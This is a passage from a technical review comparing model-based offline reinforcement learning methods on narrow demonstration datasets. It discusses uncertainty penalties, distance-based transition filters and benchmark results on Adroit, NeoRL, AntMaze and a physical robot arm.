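| The 20% with the lowest ensemble variance | 40.4 | 118.8 | 0.4 | 125.5 | 285.1 |
| The 20% that best pass the two-way check | 54.7 | 127.6 | 4.3 | 128.9 | 315.5 |

Choosing by ensemble variance did worse than keeping everything. It beat a random choice by 26 points, but 21 of those came from hammer-expert, where the random choice had a standard deviation of 24.6. On the cloned datasets it was no better than a random choice. Lyu and colleagues explain that the ensemble members learn from identical data, so they may all make the same wrong prediction with little variance.

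The forward and backward models in the two-way check also learn from the same data, but they learn different functions, so their errors may differ. In the scalar example, linear forward models that start from zero weights all predict $0.97s$ after the action $a = -s$, so their disagreement is zero. A backward model fitted the same way happens to be exactly right. Given that prediction and the action, it returns $1.47s$ instead of $s$, so the check detects the error.

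In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, the synthetic actions stay close to the demonstrations, where disagreement is low everywhere and so gives little basis for choosing between actions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well variance would constrain an actor that moves further from them.

*In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) provides newer evidence against ensemble disagreement. Kim and Sreenath trained on 100 of the 1,000 episodes in each of three locomotion datasets. On HalfCheetah, they compared several scores with the distance between the predicted and true states over a rollout.

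| Score | Correlation with rollout error | Chance of ranking a high-error rollout above a low-error one |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.31 | 63% |
| One-step prediction error | 0.58 | 72% |
| Distance of recent transitions from recorded ones | 0.79 | 84% |
| The same distance in a learned representation | 0.94 | 91% |

Over the first ten steps, the error grew from about 0.03 to 0.14 while disagreement between the models hardly changed. The models can agree on each prediction in a rollout even though the sequence has drifted away from any real trajectory.

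The gap between 0.31 and 0.94 overstates the case for two reasons. First, Kim and Sreenath plot one point per step, averaged over rollouts. The error rises at every step, so any score that also rises steadily with time will correlate well with it, and a step counter might do nearly as well. Second, they measured accumulated distance, but the new error at each step matters more for training a critic. Lu and colleagues measured that error and found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 for disagreement. Even the true one-step error correlates at only 0.58 with accumulated distance, so no penalty on single transitions could have scored well in Kim and Sreenath's test.

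### When the penalty is large enough to be safe

A penalty that covers the model's errors must be at least as large as the imaginary gain an actor can find in the model, so it also cancels real gains of the same size. By the earlier estimate, the imaginary gain is about three times as large on the hand tasks as on Hopper for the same model accuracy. With only 25 demonstrations, the hand model is probably also less accurate, so the hand's actor has to forgo much larger real improvements to be safe.

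An actor under such a penalty stays with the demonstrations and at best matches imitation. On door-human and hammer-human, even a perfect copy gets returns in the twenties. The actor may well do worse than that, because behaviour cloning learns the recorded action directly, while MOPO's actor has to find it through the critic, as the least bad choice. If the critic is slightly wrong about 24 joint commands, the actor can settle some distance from the recorded value of every one.

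No published experiment seems to vary a reward penalty on demonstration data from zero up to very large values. Lu and colleagues' search on the pen and hammer sets changed other settings along with the penalty weight, so it doesn't isolate the weight's effect. On Hopper's medium and medium-expert sets, their search produced weights of 37 and 39, far above the 1 or 5 tried in MOPO. The closest to a controlled test is in NEUBAY, where adding a penalty at a single weight helped on pen-human and hurt on pen-cloned. That result is consistent with both ways of failing, but it covers only one weight on two datasets.

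A cleaner variation exists for expert locomotion data. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, propose a method called PhyB, which applies pessimism by choosing among models. For each update, it draws $N$ models from a larger pool and keeps the $k$ whose predicted next states have the lowest values $q_i$. It then averages those values with weights

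$$\alpha_i \propto \exp(-q_i / \lambda)$$

As $\lambda$ increases, the weight shifts from being mostly on the worst model to being spread evenly across the models. On the expert sets, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.33 to 0.2 reduced the score on all three robots by 0.4% to 1.5%, and raising it to 1.0 improved all three by 1.1% to 4.8%. The effect was larger on the medium-expert sets, where drawing 12 models and keeping the worst 5 gave an average of 109.1, while drawing 5 and keeping all of them gave 117.3.

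Extra pessimism lowers the score on near-optimal data, as expected from the argument above, but not by much. The drop should be small here because staying close to an expert already gives a score of about 100. These datasets also hold around a million transitions for bodies with 3 or 6 action dimensions. They don't test what happens when a model is trained on 5,000 transitions from a mediocre demonstrator. PhyB concludes that poor data call for more pessimism, but on the random datasets the stricter setting raised the score on one robot by 3%, lowered it on another by 5% and left the third unchanged.

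### Safeguards that measure distance from the data

Several newer methods replace or supplement ensemble disagreement with a measure of how much a transition differs from the recorded ones. This measure can be high even where all the models agree. Of the four methods described here, only MoMo includes Adroit in its main experiments. The other three use walking robots, and VIPO also uses mazes.

MoMo trains a separate network to score how familiar an action is in a given state:

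$$M(s,a) = \exp\left(-\lambda \lVert f(s,a) - t \rVert^2\right)$$

The network $f$ maps each state-action pair to a point. Training moves the points for recorded pairs towards a fixed target $t$ and the points for random actions in the same states away from it, so the score $M$ is close to 1 for familiar actions and falls towards 0 for others. The actor maximises $Q(s,a) + \log M(s,a)$, which keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. The critic's target becomes $r + \gamma(Q(s',a') + \log M(s',a'))$, which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. A rollout stops when the product of its $M$ scores falls below a threshold.

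Srinivasan and Knottenbelt set that threshold at 0.98 for Adroit and 0.95 for locomotion. The Adroit threshold is strict enough that ten steps scoring 0.998 each reach it, and a single step at 0.97 ends the rollout. They stopped rollouts because the familiarity network extrapolates poorly to states outside its training data. Lu and colleagues had instead suggested penalising bad transitions without stopping, because rollouts on Hopper often recovered after a spike in the error.

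MoMo uses a single dynamics model, so its success on the Adroit hand does not depend on ensemble disagreement. Its scores with and without the model suggest that synthetic data can still help there when a distance measure controls both the actor and the rollouts.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt varied the strictness only on locomotion tasks. Lower thresholds, which allow longer departures from the data, reduced the scores. Removing the penalty from the critic's target cut the total score by 12.5%. On the medium-expert sets, doubling the strength of the familiarity score lowered the model-free version's results by 22.9% and the model-based version's by 7.1%. Synthetic data may therefore reduce the harm from too much restraint, at least where the model is good.

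VIPO tries to improve the model itself. It learns two value functions for the behaviour policy. One, $V_d$, comes from the recorded transitions, and the other, $V_m$, from the model's predictions at the same states and actions. An accurate model should make them equal, so the training loss includes their difference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log P_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_0}\left[(V_d(s) - V_m(s))^2\right]$$

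where $P_\theta$ is the model and $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states. Putting VIPO's models into MOPO raised its average over twelve locomotion datasets from 70.3 to 74.4, and doing the same for MOBILE raised it from 80.0 to 83.6. Prediction error on held-back data fell by about 30% on average, though much of that came from HalfCheetah's medium set, where it fell from 0.550 to 0.193.

The extra loss focuses training on errors that affect value, which could help the model predict when a grip fails. But it can't determine what unrecorded actions do, because both value functions describe the recorded behaviour. In the scalar example, all the wrong models would give $V_m = V_d$. On narrow data, VIPO should therefore improve the model near the demonstrations but leave its predictions elsewhere just as undetermined.

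The method of Kim and Sreenath judges short stretches of a rollout. A network encodes the most recent $k$ transitions as a vector, after training that places neighbouring stretches of the same recorded trajectory close together and stretches from unrelated trajectories far apart. The score takes the $n$ recorded vectors nearest to the new vector $z$, here called $y_1$ to $y_n$, and averages their distances from it:

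$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{\lVert z - y_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert z - y_n \rVert}{n}$$

The method discards the new transition and ends the rollout if the score exceeds a quantile of the same distance computed among recorded stretches. A separate term in the actor's objective keeps the actor close to the behaviour policy.

The filter kept between 55% and 70% of the synthetic transitions, and the average rollout lasted 6.2 steps on HalfCheetah, 4.8 on Hopper and 3.7 on Walker2d. With a tenth of the HalfCheetah data, adding synthetic transitions raised the normalised return from about 67 to about 88, compared with about 93 for the full dataset without synthetic data. The filter also beat fixed horizons and cut-offs based on ensemble disagreement on all three robots. However, a tenth of the HalfCheetah data is about 100,000 transitions, twenty times as many as in the pen demonstrations, and it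 came from a half-trained policy whose behaviour varied a lot. The method also still uses the critic's value where it cuts a rollout, so it doesn't remove the edge-of-reach problem.

Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, pass each synthetic transition through three filters before training on it. A variational autoencoder first checks whether the transition resembles the data. The second filter perturbs the inputs slightly and rejects the transition if the prediction changes too much. The third runs the model three times with different units switched off at random and rejects the transition if the results vary. Surviving transitions have their reward scaled down according to how unfamiliar they are:

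$$r_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\hat{r}}{1 + c\,(b - e)}$$

where $e$ is the autoencoder's score for the transition, $b$ a threshold and $c$ a constant. Dividing works as a penalty only when the reward is positive. A negative reward moves closer to zero, so an unfamiliar bad transition would look better than it should.

In their ablations, removing the autoencoder lowered the average locomotion score from 76.9 to 29.6. Removing the reward scaling lowered it by 13%, the random-units check by 6% and the perturbation check by 2%. As in Kim and Sreenath's experiments, similarity to the data was far more useful than the model's uncertainty.

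Even with all three filters, the synthetic data didn't help on expert locomotion data. The method averaged 102.4 there, compared with 106.1 for ReBRAC, the model-free method on which it builds. Most of the loss came from HalfCheetah, where it scored 93.7 against 105.9. On random data, it averaged 23.0 against ReBRAC's 18.7. Agand and Chen attribute the expert result to dilution, arguing that adding even carefully chosen transitions to near-optimal data makes the mixture worse. They also trained the dynamics model on a pool of expert, medium and random datasets, and a model trained only on the expert demonstrations would have been less useful.

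## Results on other narrow datasets: locomotion, mazes, real robots and images

The human datasets for the Adroit hand are narrow, small and high-dimensional, so we can't tell from their scores which property makes model-based methods fail. Other benchmarks combine these properties differently. Some pair narrow data with a simple robot and frequent rewards, one has sparse rewards, and tests on a physical arm vary how much data from other tasks the model receives.

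### Cautious policies on simple robots

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *NeoRL*, objected that earlier benchmarks contain too much exploration. A company that runs a power grid or a recommender system usually follows one cautious policy, so its logs cover few alternatives. To imitate such logs, Qin and colleagues trained SAC on each task and saved policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the expert's performance, labelled low, medium and high. They collected data with these policies, taking the policy's average action 80% of the time and sampling from its action distribution 20% of the time. Each training set came from three policies of similar quality.

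If only a fifth of the actions have noise added, the average variance of the noise is a fifth of what it would be if all of them did. By the earlier formula for the standard error, a linear model then needs five times as many transitions to estimate an action's effect equally well. Differences between the three policies add back some of the variation.

The benchmark has 52 tasks, including industrial control, stock trading and sales promotion. Its three walking robots are nearly the same as D4RL's, with 3 or 6 action dimensions, so comparing results on the two comes close to isolating the effect of narrow data. Qin and colleagues tuned seven learning methods by grid search and ranked them on every task alongside three baselines that involve no offline learning. CQL had the best average rank, 2.19. Cloning averaged 5.04 and BREMEN, a model-based method, 5.31. MOPO averaged 7.69, significantly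 worse than cloning, and only random actions ranked worse.

They also compared the medium datasets of the two benchmarks by subtracting the return of the recorded behaviour from each method's score. Summed over the three robots, CQL's improvement fell from 128.6 points on D4RL to 45.4 on NeoRL, and MOPO's from 3.8 to -27.8. CQL lost more points than MOPO on the narrower NeoRL data, but it still outperformed the recorded behaviour there, while MOPO did not. The D4RL figures come from other papers, so these drops are only a rough measure of the effect of narrowness.

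Newer methods do much better on the same robots. The table averages scores over the low, medium and high datasets for each robot. The scores come from Ni and colleagues and from *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method MOREC.

| Method | HalfCheetah (6 action dimensions) | Hopper (3) | Walker2d (6) | Average of the nine datasets |
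|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 49.8 | 36.5 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| CQL | 56.7 | 52.4 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| MOPO | 56.1 | 6.2 | 23.2 | 28.5 |
| MOBILE | 71.8 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 60.7 |
| NEUBAY | 67.5 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| VIPO | 76.3 | 68.2 | 75.4 | 73.3 |
| MOREC with MOBILE | 78.6 | 81.5 | 69.1 | 76.4 |

MOPO scores 6.2 on Hopper, where cloning scores 36.5. Hopper has only three action dimensions, so a model-based method can fail where imitation works even when the robot is low-dimensional. MOPO beats cloning on HalfCheetah but loses badly on Hopper and Walker2d. Sims and colleagues found the same split when they replaced the learned model with the true simulator. HalfCheetah's episodes also never end early, while a fall ends an episode on Hopper and Walker2d. MOPO's low scores on NeoRL may therefore come partly from value estimates that go uncorrected at the states where rollouts stop,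 or from tasks where a single bad action can ruin an episode, as well as from a poor model.

Every model-based method in the table except MOPO beats cloning by at least 15 points on average. Model-based methods can therefore succeed with narrow data on simple robots.

### Choosing among predicted next states

MOREC changes only the synthetic transitions, so it shows how much of MOPO's failure better rollouts can repair. It trains a discriminator $D(s,a,s')$ to tell recorded transitions from those of a dynamics model that learns to fool it. Averaging the discriminators from all stages of training into $\bar{D}$ gives each transition a score:

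$$r^D(s,a,s') = -\log\left(1 - \bar{D}(s,a,s')\right)$$

At each step of a rollout, MOREC samples several candidate next states from each ensemble member and draws one of them with probability proportional to $\exp(r^D/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. The rollout ends if the chosen transition scores below a fixed minimum.

Adding this procedure to MOPO raised its average score from 70.3 to 83.7 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets and from 28.5 to 70.3 on the nine NeoRL datasets. The gain was about three times as large on NeoRL, where the data is narrower. Better transitions can therefore recover most of the performance lost on narrow data, although the filter also changes which states rollouts reach and may reduce the harm from uncorrected values.

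The filter can't supply information that the recordings lack, so the discriminator, like the model, has to extrapolate to unrecorded actions. Luo and colleagues give evidence that it can extrapolate better. They simulated a refrigerator whose only state variable was temperature and whose only action was compressor power, and recorded data from a linear policy. A policy trained on filtered rollouts earned a return of -78, compared with -640 without the filter and -270 for the recorded policy. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the discriminator's score correlated at -0.76 with the model's error. However, the rollouts in that check came from a cloned policy, which should stay fairly close to the data, and medium-replay is one of the more varied datasets.

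### More data or more varied data

NeoRL provides most tasks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recorded trajectories, so the effect of more data can be tested separately from the effect of more varied data. Going from 100 to 1,000 trajectories improved five of the seven learning methods, with a large gain for BREMEN. Going to 10,000 improved only the model-free methods BCQ, CQL and CRR, while BREMEN and MOPO did worse than with 1,000. Qin and colleagues suggest that more recordings of a cautious policy add little because they cover the same narrow region. These results are averages over very different tasks, but they are consistent with the earlier argument about controllers that never vary their actions.

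Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, tested more directly when a learned model helps. They trained two model-free methods, IQL and TD3+BC, on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, first using the recordings alone and then with synthetic transitions added. A third version kept only synthetic transitions whose ensemble disagreement fell below a threshold that adjusted during training. The table sums the scores over the three robots.

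| Learner and data | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, recordings only | 192.4 | 209.5 | 288.2 |
| IQL, all synthetic data added | 79.9 | 123.5 | 130.8 |
| IQL, filtered synthetic data added | 211.9 | 222.0 | 266.2 |
| TD3+BC, recordings only | 193.5 | 187.4 | 296.0 |
| TD3+BC, all synthetic data added | 132.6 | 170.6 | 185.8 |
| TD3+BC, filtered synthetic data added | 205.0 | 204.5 | 292.8 |

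Unfiltered synthetic data lowered every total score. The drop was smallest on medium-replay, which has the fewest transitions but the most varied behaviour, and largest on medium-expert, which has the most transitions. Variety therefore mattered more than size. Filtering turned the drop into a gain on medium and medium-replay but not on medium-expert. Some of the gains are small compared with the variation between seeds, especially on Hopper.

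Unfiltered synthetic data lowered TD3+BC's score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert set from 89.3 to 0.8, which is surprising given its cloning term. This probably happened because the training data now included the actor's own synthetic actions. If the cloning term also applied to those actions, it no longer held the actor near the demonstrator. IQL loses its protection in a similar way, because it avoids evaluating actions outside the training data, but synthetic actions become part of that data. A method that ties the policy to recorded behaviour should therefore use only the real recordings for that purpose.

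Fu, Wu and Boulet also used a strong online agent to rank the actions that four offline methods and a cloned policy chose in the same states. COMBO, the only model-based method, chose the best action in 24% to 41% of states and the worst in 21% to 33%, depending on the dataset. The researchers argue that a policy with this mixture can do well on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but that on Walker2d the bad actions end the episode early. A robot hand that drops its object after one bad action is probably like Walker2d in this respect.

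### Mazes with a distant reward

AntMaze, another part of D4RL, puts a four-legged robot with 8 action dimensions in a maze. The robot earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Each of the six datasets holds 1 million transitions. A planner chose waypoints and a learned controller steered the robot between them, so the recorded paths follow narrow corridors and avoid collisions. A model trained on them has few examples of what happens when the robot walks into a wall.

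The table shows the scores that Ni and colleagues collected, averaged over the two datasets for each maze size. LEQ is a 2025 model-based method that they class as conservative.

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 14.9 | 15.5 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| COMBO | 68.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| MOBILE, best reported settings | 48.7 | 33.1 | 4.9 | 28.9 |
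| NEUBAY | 70.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 28.9 |
| ADMPO | 85.1 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 37.7 |
| LEQ | 82.7 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 64.9 |

Every method except LEQ falls below the recorded behaviour in the large maze, although the robot, the reward rule and the number of transitions are the same in every maze. In a larger maze, the reward lies further from the start and the same million transitions have to cover more ground. Settings matter too, since MOBILE scored zero on all six datasets in the comparison published with LEQ but averaged 28.9 in the one published with ADMPO.

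LEQ scored 59.4 on the same large-maze recordings, so a lack of information in the data can't explain the failures there. On NeoRL, however, LEQ averages 63.6, below NEUBAY and VIPO.

Ni and colleagues examined why NEUBAY fails in the larger mazes. Its agents often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls, and they received no useful reward signal until they reached the goal. Even a light uncertainty penalty made things worse. On the four datasets where NEUBAY scored clearly above zero, a penalty weight of 0.04 lowered its average score from 43.2 to 5.0. In these experiments, the robot lost 1 point at every step until it reached the goal. If an actor has never found the goal, its expected reward is the same wherever it goes, so a penalty on unfamiliar moves probably encourages it to stay put. Since LEQ is also conservative, the problem seems to be this form of pessimism rather than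 pessimism in general.

Uncorrected values at the end of rollouts explain less of the failure on AntMaze than on locomotion. Ending rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement ruined NEUBAY's locomotion scores but lowered its AntMaze average only from 43.2 to 32.7. This may be partly because NEUBAY learned mostly from recorded data in the mazes. On all four datasets, the best setting gave recorded transitions 95% of the weight in training, the highest share that Ni and colleagues tried.

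### Sorting 33 datasets by coverage

Ni and colleagues sorted the 33 datasets in their study by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the task the data cover. They then counted how often NEUBAY was the best method or statistically tied with it.

| Group | Datasets included | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | D4RL random, NeoRL low, door and hammer, one small-maze dataset | 5 of 11 |
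| Medium quality, moderate coverage | D4RL medium-replay and medium-expert, pen-cloned | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | D4RL medium, NeoRL medium and high, pen-human, the other five mazes | 3 of 15 |

NEUBAY was among the best on 5 of 7 moderate-coverage datasets but only 3 of 15 narrow ones, which supports the view that narrow coverage hurts. The grouping is rough, though, because Ni and colleagues judged coverage by how each dataset was made and did not measure it. They put medium-expert in the moderate group, although elsewhere they describe it as narrower than medium-replay. If the three medium-expert datasets were moved to the narrow group, NEUBAY would be among the best on at least 2 of 4 moderate datasets and at most 6 of 18 narrow ones. The difference would be in the same direction, but the moderate group would have only four datasets.

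The grouping also reflects NEUBAY's design more than model-based learning in general. NEUBAY uses no pessimism and does not keep its policy close to the recorded behaviour. In the comparison by Ni and colleagues, the best score on each of NeoRL's medium and high datasets comes from a model-based method. On D4RL's Hopper medium set, adding an uncertainty penalty with a weight of 0.2 raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. The same weight lowered its average over the NeoRL datasets from 64.7 to 59.8, so no single amount of pessimism suits all narrow data.

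### A physical robot arm

*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the few comparisons on hardware that includes a model-based method. A Franka arm with a gripper (8 degrees of freedom) had to reach a position, slide a glass lid, lift the lid, or pick it up and place it on a board. Hand-written controllers generated about 3,000 trajectories across these four tasks, most of them successful. The lifting set alone has 609 trajectories, compared with 25 in an Adroit human set. Cameras tracked tags on the lid, so the policies received positions instead of images.

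Zhou and colleagues used MOReL as the model-based method and added a cloning term to it. They scored each test run by its highest reward, where about 1 means success, and averaged 12 runs per policy. The table compares training on a task's own recordings with training on the pooled recordings of the three lid tasks.

| Task | Cloning, own data | Cloning, pooled data | MOReL, own data | MOReL, pooled data |
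|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.715 |
| Lift | 0.823 | 0.609 | 0.678 | 0.896 |
| Pick and place | 0.818 | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.753 |

When trained on a single task's recordings, MOReL scored below cloning in all three cases, but well above zero. Pooling the recordings from all three tasks raised its lifting score by 0.22, more than chance would easily explain with 12 runs, while its other gains were within the noise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that realistic data from any task can help a dynamics model, since the arm and the lid obey the same physics. Pooling also quadrupled the number of transitions for lifting, so the effect of more varied data can't be separated from the effect of more data. Cloning got worse with pooling because it copies actions from all three tasks without using a reward to tell them apart.

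Two features of this study make it easier than Adroit for a learned model. Zhou and colleagues supplied the reward function, which avoids the errors of a learned reward. They also tested actions expressed as target joint positions and as small changes from the current position. On pick-and-place, MOReL crashed the arm violently with target positions but scored 0.750 with small changes, probably because each command could move the arm only a little. AWAC and IQL, which are model-free, also crashed with some versions of the target positions, so the learned model isn't the only cause of crashes.

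One test of generalisation removed every sliding trajectory that started in the centre of the table from the training data. MOReL's score from the centre rose from 0.776 with the full data to 0.793 without those trajectories, while cloning's fell from 0.791 to 0.764. The centre lies between two regions that the data cover, so this tests interpolation and gives little evidence about actions far from any demonstration. In another test, policies trained on fixed goals had to drag the lid along moving ones. MOReL and the other offline methods largely traced the curves, while the cloned policy got stuck on several shapes.

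*RB2* (2022), a benchmark for robot manipulation, also includes safeguards against narrow data. It trains MOReL's dynamics model on demonstrations, noisy versions of them and random movements, so the training data include the effects of other actions. Its planner starts from a cloned policy, which keeps the first proposals close to the demonstrations.

### Images and the question of dimension

Image observations have thousands of inputs, but the tasks often have only a few action dimensions. A model can compress each image into a short vector and predict the next vector, so large observations needn't make the dynamics hard to learn. The image-based experiments by Sims and colleagues suggested that coverage matters with images too, but the results were too noisy to be conclusive.

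Action dimensions are harder to compress. A short code can describe a demonstrator's coordinated finger movements, but an actor that controls each joint separately can still produce movements outside that pattern.

None of these comparisons varies only the number of action dimensions. MOPO fails on Hopper, so a collapse can happen even in low dimensions, and NEUBAY scores 91.3 on pen-cloned, so 24 action dimensions don't always lead to one. Pen-human differs from the NeoRL datasets in dimension, contact and size, with 5,000 transitions against at least about 200,000. Cutting a NeoRL dataset for Hopper to 5,000 transitions would remove the difference in size. If MOREC or VIPO still beat cloning on it, dimension and contact would be the most likely causes of the gap on pen-human. If they collapsed, the small number of demonstrations could explain much of the gap.

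The effect of sparse reward is just as hard to isolate, because the mazes combine it with narrow corridors and frequent contact, and Adroit combines its bonuses with small or narrow datasets. But the maze results show that the distance to the reward matters when the robot and the number of transitions stay fixed. An Adroit pen episode lasts at most 100 steps, compared with 1,000 in the larger mazes, so a distant reward is a less likely cause of failure on the pen task than on AntMaze.
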